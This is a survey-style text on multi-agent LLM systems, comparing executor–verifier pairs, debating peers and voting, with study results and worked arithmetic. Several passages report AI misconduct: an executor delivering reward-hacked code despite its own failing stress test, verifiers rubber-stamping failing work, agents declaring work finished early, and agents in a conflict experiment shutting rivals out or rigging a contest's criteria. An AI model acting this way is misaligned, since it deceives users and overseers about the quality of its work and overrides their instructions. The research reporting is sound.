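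They also ran a small test with a known answer, which involved matching nine invoices with expense records to find a $40 discrepancy. A single agent found it in 6 of 10 trials, and the full system found it in 18 of 20. When they asked the single agent to verify a correct answer, it abandoned the answer in 3 of 5 trials. The full system had a planner and several critics, and took at least twice as long, so this test does not show the effect of the veto alone either.

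### Criteria, versions and timing

A verifier that sets its criteria after seeing the work may base them on the work itself. For example, it may see a password reset link that lasts a week and decide that a week is reasonable. If it had set a 30-minute limit in advance, the link would fail. The executor also needs the criteria early. In one arrangement that Kim and colleagues tested, the executor had only a short brief, while the verifier had the full requirements. On hard tasks, this pair did no measurably better than an executor working alone from the brief.

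Criteria set early can still be unclear. Sauron and the human judges disagreed on 65 verdicts, and 62 of those disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the agent had done. Sun and colleagues have one role test the criteria before anyone applies them, by trying to describe a wrong result that would meet every criterion or a correct result that would fail one. For example, "The link expires" is too loose because a link that expires after a year would meet it, while "The link expires after exactly 1,800 seconds" may be so strict that it rejects a correct result.

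A verdict should apply only to the version the verifier judged. Suppose the verifier approves the reset page, and the executor then tidies the code and breaks the expiry check. If the harness has recorded only that "the reset page" passed, users will get the broken version. Sun and colleagues tie evidence to a digest, a short code calculated from the content, which changes whenever the content does. When the executor revises a claim, everything that depends on it becomes out of date. *Apodex 1.1* describes a similar safeguard at delivery, when the harness compares the promised files with an earlier snapshot so that an old file with the right name cannot pass as a new one.

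The verifier can check each step or wait for the finished result. Checking each step keeps later steps from building on an error. In the invoice task, the critic noticed that the data extracted from the healthcare invoices had no invoice numbers, and the extraction step took four attempts to pass. Without the check, the later steps would have run normally and produced a plausible but wrong match rate.

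But a step can be wrong and do no harm, because the executor may replace it later or reach the right result another way. Sun and colleagues' program marks refuted intermediate claims, but it passes or fails the finished work only on conditions derived from the task. A check at the end can also find faults that appear only when the parts run together, such as a link that works in the email but leads to a page the login system blocks. Sun and colleagues' trials with a working agent checked both the intermediate claims and the finished work, so the gains don't show which kind of check helped more.

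### Checking actions and checking results

The record of actions and the finished result reveal different faults. Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs of runs, with a planted fault in one run of each pair, covering 13 kinds of fault. They scored each verifier by the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of clean runs it flagged. A verifier that read the agent's final message and the full record scored 0.71. One that compared files and accounts before and after the work scored 0.08.

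The order was reversed for actions that silently failed to change anything, such as a save command that saved nothing. The verifier that compared states scored 1.00 on these faults, while the one that read the record scored −0.20 because it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. The record showed that the agent had issued the command, but the failure was visible only in the state. Sauron, which could compare the record with the state, scored 1.00 on these faults and 0.95 overall. The researchers designed both the faults and the winning system, so the size of its lead needs independent confirmation.

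In the password feature, the record might show the executor setting the expiry to 30 minutes, but someone would still have to try an old link to discover that the server doesn't apply the setting.

A verifier can seem not to need the record when the executor reports honestly. In ordinary runs, one of the verifiers limited to the final state scored 0.90 on criteria about the executor's conduct, such as whether it had used the required sources. The verifier could sometimes infer the answer from the final state or from what the executor had said. In the test with planted faults, some involving fabricated claims, the same verifier flagged 52% of the faulty runs and 43% of the clean ones. The conduct criteria mostly concern steps the executor should have taken, but a monitor looking for forbidden steps needs the record for the same reason.

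### How unequal roles fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) analysed 150 records of runs with expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure. The full collection has over 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues summarise the 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Verification failures are especially serious for an executor and a verifier, because there is no third agent to catch a bad verdict before it reaches the user.

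Kim and colleagues have since counted bad verdicts directly, on tasks with an automatic grader. When verifiers gave a verdict on failing work, they approved it 49.4% of the time. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some verifiers approved the work without inspecting the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it was complete. All three models are smaller ones, and the verifiers did not have permission to run code, so these figures are weak evidence about a strong model that can test the program. People were hardly more careful. When one person worked with two agents, the typical session lasted three minutes, and 16 of 17 sessions ended in approval.

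The opposite failure, blocking good work, was less common in these runs, and every verifier rejected less than 19% of the passing work. It often comes from reading criteria too strictly, which accounted for 48 of Sauron's 65 disagreements with human judges. Sun and colleagues' system missed two of the 36 contested tasks because it rejected the only successful attempt over the literal wording of one clause. It also rejected a successful video-processing program for importing a standard Python module that the task had not listed.

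A verifier can make a team worse. On 155 tasks run with Gemini 3 Flash, the most lenient of the three models, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points out of 100. The team of three beat a single agent by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, but trailed it by 7 to 10 points on the three fifths where it scored highest. This is consistent with review having more room to lower the score of good work. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to edits by the verifier, but the verifier only had permission to read the code, so the cause is uncertain.

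An executor that knows the criteria may also work to satisfy them and neglect their purpose. One Terminal-Bench task asked for fast code to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The submitted code was fast and passed the benchmark's tests, but rounding errors made it return a wrong vector for some two-by-two matrices. The tests checked the code's answer on only one random matrix of each size, and timed it on hundreds more but discarded those answers. The system of Sun and colleagues tried 4,083 inputs and found a counterexample. They call the code reward hacking, although they demonstrate only a numerical error that the tests missed. Still, the executor delivered the code even though one of its own stress tests had shown such a failure. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the executor the requirements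 but not the exact tests.

An executor may also take less care when it knows that someone will check. The high rate of objections in the sessions of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues doesn't show whether this happens, because they did not run the same requests without critics. Testing it requires comparing the executor's first drafts with and without a verifier. Sun and colleagues report one such comparison, on a FrontierMath problem. The agent working alone and the agent with a verifier first gave the same wrong answer, which the second agent corrected after the verifier refuted it. One problem is far too little evidence to rule out carelessness elsewhere.

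Finally, a pair with one verifier depends on that verifier returning a verdict. In Kim and colleagues' runs, 942 verdicts on failing work were missing. Counting them as rejections lowers the share of failing work approved from 49.4% to 22.3%. But a harness that treats missing verdicts as rejections will also block good work whenever the verifier crashes.

Additional checks help most when they examine different things. Removing the comparison with published literature from the agent in *FactReview* lowered the share of known problems it found by 14.6 percentage points, and removing any of its other checks also lowered that share. By contrast, the final critic in the study by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues fixed only 7 of the 48 sessions that the earlier critics had not fixed. A pair can have a second kind of check without a third agent if the harness runs the tests itself and rejects any approval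 given when they fail.

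## What two equal peers can and cannot achieve

Two equal peers have no verifier that could wrongly block good work or approve bad work. But when they disagree, neither has the authority to decide which is right, which limits how much the second agent can add.

### From two separate answers to one

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe a common procedure in which agents answer a question and then read each other's answers. With two agents, it has four steps:

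1. Each agent answers without seeing the other's answer.
2. The harness gives each agent the other's answer, along with the question and its own earlier answer.
3. Both agents revise at the same time, treating what they have read as advice.
4. The harness compares the revised answers. If they match, the work is finished. If they don't, the harness runs another round or applies a rule for ties.

Answering independently first matters because an agent that reads its partner's answer before forming its own may simply follow it. In some systems the agents speak in turn, so the second never gives an independent answer. Choi and colleagues mention this variant but did not test it.

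Having both agents revise at the same time treats them equally, but if each persuades the other, they swap answers and disagree as much as before, and some exchanges never end.

The comparison is simple when the answer is a number or a letter, but two versions of the password-reset page won't match line by line, so the harness has to compare how they behave. It can run the same tests on both and list the differences, such as a link that one version accepts twice and the other only once. For written reports, Choi and colleagues suggest comparing meaning instead of wording, which requires a measure of similarity and a threshold for calling two texts the same.

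### Debate before a judge

"Debate" can also involve a third party. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. The debaters are equals, but they compete and never have to agree. The aim is to let people judge questions that are too hard for them to answer alone. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

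Two peers who check each other have to reach the decision themselves. Many experiments only partly meet this condition. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), two debaters answered separately and criticised each other, but another model call then produced the final answer. The accuracy of such a system depends partly on that final call, so it may be higher or lower than the two debaters could achieve alone.

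### Why two votes are not a majority

Two agents can only agree or tie, while a group of three can outvote one member. Suppose the harness accepts any answer the two agents share and picks one of their answers at random when they disagree.

Let *a* be the share of questions the first agent gets right, *b* the share the second gets right, and *c* the share they both get right. Then only the first agent is right on *a* − *c* of the questions, and only the second on *b* − *c*. The coin picks the right answer in half of those cases, so the accuracy of the pair is:

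*c* + ½(*a* − *c*) + ½(*b* − *c*) = ½(*a* + *b*)

The *c* cancels out. The pair is exactly as accurate as the average of its members, however their errors are related.

Now replace the coin with a tie-breaker that picks the right answer with probability *q* whenever exactly one agent is right. If *D* is the share of questions on which exactly one agent is right, the accuracy becomes:

½(*a* + *b*) + *D*(*q* − ½)

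Two equal peers are more accurate than one agent only if they sometimes disagree and the right answer can then be picked more often than chance. Suppose each agent is right on 80% of two-option questions and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of questions, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on the other 32%. A tie-breaker that picks the right answer in 75% of the disagreements raises accuracy from 80% to 88%. The table shows how the result changes when the errors are correlated.

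| Errors of two agents, each 80% accurate | Both right | Exactly one right | Accuracy with a coin | Accuracy with a 75% tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 60% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Independent | 64% | 32% | 80% | 88% |
| Half of each agent's errors coincide | 70% | 20% | 80% | 85% |
| Always coincide | 80% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

The harness can break a tie between the agents by running a test. Discussion can also break it, if the agent with the wrong answer concedes more often than the agent with the right one.

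A discussion has to work even better when one agent is stronger than the other. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, settling disagreements by coin flip makes the pair right 80% of the time, which is worse than using the stronger agent alone. If their errors are independent, exactly one agent is right on 34% of all questions, and the stronger agent is the one who is right on 27% of all questions. The discussion would have to reach the right answer on more than 79% of the questions where exactly one agent is right for the pair to do better than the stronger agent alone.

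A third agent can also break a tie. If it is also 80% accurate and its errors are independent of the others', it picks the right answer 80% of the time, and a majority vote of the three is right on 89.6% of questions. Two agents who discuss their disagreements and choose the right answer in 75% of them do slightly worse.

A pair can be useful even without a tie-breaker, because an answer both agents give is more likely to be right. The two agents with independent errors agree on 68% of questions and are right on 94% of those, so a person could check only the remaining 32%. If half of each agent's errors coincide, they agree on 80% of questions but are right on only 87.5% of those.

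### Does discussion find the right answer?

In Choi and colleagues' theory, discussion is no better than flipping a coin to choose between the two agents' answers. An agent's belief consists of a weight for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. For example, an agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 60%. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

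For two such agents, the first round can go three ways:

- Both give the right answer (36% of the time), and each agent's belief in it rises to 5/7, or 71%.
- They give different answers (48%), and the belief falls to 4/7, or 57%.
- Both give the wrong answer (16%), and the belief falls to 3/7, or 43%.

The average of these beliefs, weighted by how often each case occurs, is still 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round always equals its present value. Further rounds therefore don't help either. In this example, the first exchange raises the agents' chance of agreeing from 52% to 54% but doesn't make them more likely to be right.

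The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from, itself included. Two identical agents that read each other's answers always meet this condition. Two different agents may not meet it, but the average of their beliefs stays the same in expectation if they hold those beliefs equally firmly. Suppose one starts at 80% and the other at 60%, each with a total weight of 5. After one exchange, their expected beliefs are about 77% and 63%, so the average is still 70%.

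A more important assumption is that every answer adds the same weight, whether right or wrong, and that the reasons given for it add nothing. This rules out judging an answer by its reasons, which a tie-breaker needs to do. For example, the theory doesn't cover an agent that abandons its answer after seeing a counterexample. The theorem therefore describes agents that exchange votes, and only experiments can show whether agents that exchange arguments do better.

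Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They compared debates of two, three and five rounds with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1-8B, a single agent averaged 62.0%, the best form of debate 69.9%, and the vote 72.4%. Debate beat the vote on a few sets, including common-sense questions with Qwen. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting scored within two percentage points of each other on all four sets tested.

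Some of the earlier gains from debate may be due to how researchers extracted the answers. Using an older extraction method on school mathematics problems, Choi and colleagues found that debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the agents to state their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. The older method had marked some correct answers wrong because it failed to find them in the text.

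The experiments support voting more clearly than they support the theory. Choi and colleagues call the agents' average accuracy essentially flat over five rounds, but with Qwen it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The round-by-round figures also seem to start after the agents' first exchange. If they do, that exchange lowered accuracy sharply on arithmetic, where Qwen agents averaged 81% working alone but the first figure is 54%. The martingale theory predicts no change on average.

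Like review by a verifier, discussion that is not neutral has a break-even point. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, assumes that each round corrects a wrong agent with one fixed probability and misleads a right agent with another. If these probabilities are 20% and 10%, accuracy moves towards 20/(20 + 10), or 67%, rising if it starts below that level and falling if it starts above.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate favour correct answers. In one version, they used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, and accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Real work has no answer key, but a coding pair can approximate one if the harness keeps any version that passes a reliable test. In more practical versions, agents kept or adopted the majority answer from the previous round, which brought debate's accuracy close to that of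 voting. A pair can't do this because two agents that disagree have no majority.

### What the same budget buys without a partner

When agents exchange messages, they use computation that could instead produce more separate answers. This computation is usually measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts every message twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it, and compares a team with the best single agent using the same total amount of computation.

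By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's accounting, two agents that each answer, read the other's answer and revise once use as many tokens as 4 + 2*r* separate answers, where *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. If the question and the answer are equally long, *r* is ½ and the exchange uses as many tokens as five answers. A vote over five independent answers, each 80% accurate, is right 94% of the time. To match that accuracy, the two agents would have to settle about 94% of their disagreements correctly. In practice, answers from one model share errors, which makes the vote less accurate but also leaves the pair with fewer disagreements to settle.

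In theory, agents with the same context should gain little from an exchange. Anything one agent tells the other is derived from material that both already have, so the message can't contain new information about the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version of this, as do Tran and Kiela. The result assumes an ideal reader that extracts everything from its context, but real models miss things, especially in long or cluttered text. An exchange can then help by making the agents think longer or by drawing attention to a detail that one of them overlooked. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) models the trade-off between thinking longer and reading a peer's answer under a shared token budget. In the model, voting over separate answers does at least as well as debate unless reading a peer's answer raises the best accuracy an agent could reach.

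Tran and Kiela's experiment comes closest to testing two equal peers. They gave a single agent and a two-agent debate the same number of thinking tokens (tokens spent on reasoning before the answer) and asked questions that require several facts in sequence. With 100 tokens, the debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0% and the debate 38.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced one of the debate's better results, scoring 66% in debate and 60% alone on one set of questions. However, the visible reasoning of single Gemini agents stopped well short of the budget, so the debate may have used more computation.

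Other comparisons mostly point the same way:

- In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their own answers in isolation did as well as debating agents or better on a set of hard exam questions, with all three models tested.
- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting. Debate fixed some answers and spoiled others, and most of these changes cancelled out.
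- Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found that 53 of the 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer no longer favoured the team when the alternative was several sampled answers. Against sampled or budget-matched alternatives, teams were behind by 4.2 percentage points on average. One study, which the audit put in a separate category, favoured the team.

These experiments mostly use questions with short answers, which are easy to vote on. There is no obvious way to vote on two versions of a reset page, so the case against discussion is weaker for that kind of work.

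### Peers on longer tasks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built *TeamBench*, tested agents that use tools over many steps. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with a single agent and four kinds of team. In one kind, peer agents exchanged views until they reached a consensus. In another, an orchestrator divided up the work and combined the results, so it was more a manager than a verifier. The table gives success rates for the five benchmarks for which the paper describes both kinds of team in detail.

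| Task | Single agent | Peers | Team with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software problems | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

Averaged across all six benchmarks, the single agent scored 46.6%, the peers 47.7% and the team with an orchestrator 46.3%. The task mattered far more than the arrangement. Financial analysis splits into parts, such as news, company filings and operations, which agents can research in parallel. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams spent their effort dividing a job that one agent could finish in three turns.

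We can learn little from these results about whether the peers checked each other well. On financial analysis, agents that never communicated improved on the single agent's score by at least 57%, compared with 74.5% for the peers, so most of the gain didn't need discussion. The team without communication joined its members' outputs instead of voting, so the study lacks the comparison with voting that was the strongest evidence against debate in *Debate or Vote*.

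It is also unclear whether the peers and the single agent had equal budgets. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but they also report that the peers took 26 turns, compared with 7 for the single agent, and completed about a third as many tasks per thousand tokens.

From these results, the researchers derive a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Review by a verifier has a similar limit. However, the statistical term behind the 45% rule lost significance when they corrected for testing many terms at once, and also when they allowed for results from the same benchmark being related. Office tasks were an exception to the rule, because peers did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded on 62.9% of them. The study's test of team size went straight from one agent to three, so it has no result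 for a pair.

### Where equals have an advantage

The strongest reason to use equal peers is that each may know something the other doesn't. Suppose one agent can read the web server's settings and the other can read the database's, and password links expire on time only if the server and database use the same time zone. Neither agent can tell from its own settings whether the links will expire on time, but together they can. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a similar example with three agents to show that facts that are useless separately can settle a question when combined.

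However, agents often fail to combine their facts. In Anthropic's experiment with four agents, each agent had only some of the facts about a choice, and the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of runs, while groups using other models did so in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts came close to 100%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave an open model a similar task with four options, and the debating agents did worse than guessing. Putting all the facts into one context is safer if the harness can do it. Peers make more sense when it can't, because the material is too long or because one agent isn't allowed to see what the other sees.

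Two equal peers can also avoid having a single point of failure. If one peer crashes, the other still has a complete answer, whereas if a verifier crashes, the executor's work is left unchecked. Peers have this advantage only if the harness accepts an answer from one agent. If it requires both to approve, either agent can stop the work, so the pair is easier to block than an executor working alone.

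With equal peers, the designer also doesn't have to decide in advance which agent should do what. Kim and colleagues tried teams that mixed strong and weak models on web research. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams did worse than teams of only strong models, by 12.6 percentage points on average. Mixed teams of peers did 2 points better, mostly thanks to their stronger members. The comparison covers only 13 combinations on one benchmark, but it suggests that assigning roles poorly can be worse than not assigning them.

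In Anthropic's search for security holes, 45 coordinating agents running Mythos Preview chose their own work and found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Independent agents running the same model found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating agents built their own tools, and some specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. The comparison was uneven, though, because Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so a developer could reasonably use both. Anthropic did not run the group without peer review or without its arbiter, so we can't tell how much either contributed.

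In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based text fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. A second specified the teams, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, but because all the games were bad, the experiment was unlikely to reveal an advantage for any of them.

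The choice of model changed how the agents worked together much more than the prompts did. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned most of their changes. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts because each kept largely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Two peers that keep to their own halves of the password feature may finish quickly, but neither corrects the other's code.

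Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, also found that roles mattered little. They gave the same questions to teams that differed in one respect at a time. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often they failed. A hierarchy made the group's answer switch back and forth less often but did not reduce failures overall. Letting the agents look up documents had a much larger effect. On questions that combine several facts, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The teams had at least three members, most of them running small open models, so the size of the effect may differ for a pair of strong agents.

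## When equal agents cannot settle a disagreement

Two equal agents that disagree may never reach a decision. They can repeat their positions, keep changing them without agreeing, or stay busy while neither does the hard part of the work. Any of these stalemates can use up the budget for the whole task.

### Repeating, swapping and avoiding

Suppose the two agents disagree about whether the password-reset link expires. One writes, "The link expires after 30 minutes. The limit is in the settings file." The other replies, "The server never reads that file, so the link doesn't expire." The first repeats that the file sets a 30-minute limit, and the second repeats that the server never reads it. They could go on like this until the harness stops them, because neither has opened a link more than 30 minutes old to see whether it still works.

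Agents that give way easily can also get stuck, because they may swap positions when both revise at once. If each agent independently adopts the other's position with probability *s* after an exchange, they settle only when exactly one switches, which has probability 2*s*(1 − *s*).

| Chance that each agent switches | Chance of settling in one round | Still divided after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
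| 10% | 18% | 55% |
| 30% | 42% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 18% | 55% |

Two very stubborn agents therefore stall as often as two very compliant ones. A pair with one of each does much better, settling 82% of disagreements in a single round if one agent switches 90% of the time and the other 10%. Having the agents revise in turn also prevents swaps, but then the outcome depends on which agent revises first. In real exchanges, the probabilities will change from round to round. The calculation also does not depend on which answer is right.

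A stalemate can also look like progress. The two agents might reword error messages and tidy each other's code for hours while neither builds the part that creates and stores the links, which is harder and more likely to draw objections.

Some of these problems appeared in the first pairs of chat models. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired a model playing a user who gives instructions with another playing an assistant who carries them out. In early trials, the two sometimes exchanged messages without end. Some assistants repeated their instructions or gave empty replies, and some pairs switched roles. The researchers responded with stricter prompts, which included the order "Never flip roles!" and left it to the "user" to declare the task complete. Those models are long out of date, but the trials show that unequal roles alone do not prevent loops.

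### Agreement that breaks up

Discussion can divide agents that had agreed. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) gave medical questions to three agents running the open model Qwen 2.5 72B. The agents answered separately, read each other's answers and revised once. On 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, all three disagreed on 0.4% before the exchange and 15.2% after it. On 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, most of which offer more options, the share rose from 5.6% to 14.2%. When the agents ran Llama 3.3 70B, all three disagreed on only 2% of 100 MedThink-Bench questions after the exchange.

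It is odd that reading each other's answers would push three agents towards three different answers. Some of these splits may be replies from which the harness could not extract an answer, a problem that Choi and colleagues found had distorted earlier debate results. Where the splits are real, a pair would do no better, because when three agents all give different answers, any two of them also disagree.

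Wang and Yang avoided the splits with a stricter format, the Grounded Debate Protocol. Each agent makes specific claims and supports each one with a named medical fact. During the debate, it must also say whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim by another agent, and it must cite a fact of its own if it disagrees. It may change its answer only if it sees better support for another answer or finds an error in its own reasoning. With this protocol, 0.4% of questions had no majority after debate. The agents needed no extra calls to the model, and their output grew by about 9%.

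The protocol was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than ordinary debate on Qwen and 6 points less accurate on Llama, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The "illusion" in the paper's title is that agents who give the same answer share the same reasons. In its example, three agents recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible accounts of how it works. After ordinary debate, the agents' explanations contradicted each other less often but became less similar. The drop in contradictions may come from leaving out the questions without a majority. Under the protocol, the explanations became more similar, and the agents stated their remaining conflicts more openly. Two coding agents with incompatible reasons might agree that the reset page is safe and then disagree about the next change to it.

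A majority can also change after another round. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents answer 17 to a mathematics problem and a third answers 13, which is correct. After they read each other's reasoning, one of the first two finds its mistake, and 13 becomes the majority answer. A harness that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

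Ruan and colleagues therefore built a harness that accepts an answer only if it keeps its majority for a set number of rounds. On school mathematics problems, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy, and requiring two rounds gave about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy. In a pair, the same rule would require both agents to keep the same answer for two rounds in a row.

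They also prove that answers never get worse from one round to the next if an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. To check this assumption, they paired a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the weak model changed 64 of its 100 answers after the exchange, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. The strong model changed one answer. On competition mathematics, the weak model improved from 3% to 54%, but the solutions it had read were right 70% of the time, so it did not meet the proof's assumption.

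This is the favourable case in the arithmetic above, where one agent is stubborn and the other compliant. Here the stubborn agent was usually the more capable one, but two peers of equal ability have no such difference to rely on.

### Equal coding agents at Cursor

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, first had agents of equal status claim tasks in a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two would claim the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor also found that agents with equal status avoided the hardest work.

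Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still picked small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a difficult feature, and they worked for long periods without progress. Two agents would spend less time waiting for a lock than twenty, so that slowdown doesn't apply to a pair. But a pair may also avoid difficult work, because Lin attributes that behavior to the lack of hierarchy.

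Cursor next separated the roles. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a planner that set out the work, an executor responsible for finishing it, workers that carried out the tasks, and a judge that decided whether to run another cycle. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the system was only as fast as its slowest worker and could not easily change its plan. Cursor then had the executor do the planning too, but with so many duties the executor stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the work finished too early. In the final design, planners are responsible for parts of the project and leave all the coding to workers, which do not plan the project.

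Lin later reported in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that even the planners could reach a stalemate, with two that knew about each other sometimes changing the same files back and forth. To test a revised system, Cursor had the old and new versions rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its manual. Running on Grok 4.5, the old version made 68,000 changes in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new version's pace. It also ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, while the new version had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

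All three accounts come from Cursor. The company changed many things between the two versions, including the software that records changes, so we can't tell how much any single remedy contributed.

### Disagreements over facts and conflicts over goals

Two agents can know all the same facts and still disagree if their instructions set different goals. Suppose they are deciding whether password reset links should last 30 minutes or a day, which is a choice between security and convenience. One has instructions to make the page as secure as possible, and the other has instructions to reduce customer complaints. They can find out whether an old link still works by opening one, but that doesn't settle how long links should last. More debate can at best find a compromise that satisfies both sets of instructions.

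Anthropic tested a conflict of this kind. Three agents running the same model each had instructions to rewrite the same server program, but in three different programming languages, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model and sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, for example by standing down.
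- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Withdrawal:** all but one agent gave up.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. These final outcomes leave out earlier events in some Mythos runs, where one agent won by force and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce.

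At first, all the models tended to assume that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. Once the agents recognised that the others simply had conflicting instructions, they often agreed to a truce, and in many of these runs they asked for a person to intervene.

Agents may agree to a truce that their users don't want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to find which version of the program performed best. In one run, the agent writing in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour its own version. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. The contest replaced a conflict over goals with the question of which program performed best, although no user had asked for the fastest program.

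A harness could sort many disagreements by asking each agent what result would change its mind. If both agents name the same test, the harness can run it. If neither can name one, they probably disagree about the goal, and more discussion is unlikely to help.

### When to stop the discussion

The simplest remedy is a cap on rounds. A cap ends the discussion but may leave the disagreement unsettled, so the harness also needs a default, such as leaving the code unchanged. The right cap depends on the task. Ruan and colleagues found that three models needed an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on school mathematics and 4.1 on competition mathematics. Always running four rounds would waste about two on the easier problems. Stopping as soon as the agents agree would avoid this, but a cap of four would still cut off many of the harder discussions.

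The harness also needs a time limit, because one agent may take far longer than the other. In the same measurements, the slowest model took 11 to 64 times as long as the fastest to complete a round. A pair has to wait for both agents, unlike a group of three, which can continue once two members agree.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, replaces the fixed number of rounds with a statistical test that the mathematician Abraham Wald devised. The procedure has three steps:

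1. After each round, another model acts as a judge and scores how closely the agents' positions match, from 0 to 1.
2. A program calculates how likely that score is in a debate that has converged, divides this by how likely it is in one that hasn't, and takes the logarithm. The two likelihoods come from a sample of earlier debates.
3. The program adds this number to a running total. If the total reaches 2.94, the debate ends with a consensus. If it falls to −2.94, the debate ends without one. Otherwise the agents continue, up to a maximum of eight rounds.

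The limit of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, chosen to keep each kind of wrong verdict to about 5%. In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the total, which is enough to declare a consensus at once. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, which ends the debate without a consensus. A score near 0.55 adds almost nothing, so the debate continues.

In simulations, the rule took about 2.4 to 2.6 rounds on average, and 23% to 38% of cases ended without consensus. This is weak evidence about real agents because Morandi generated the scores from formulas and chose the parameters so that the average number of rounds would match a target.

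Morandi also tested the rule on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 200 questions of each type. This time the sample debates were sorted by whether they had ended in a right or wrong answer.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| School mathematics | Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 |
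| School mathematics | Sequential rule | 97.0% | 4.1 |
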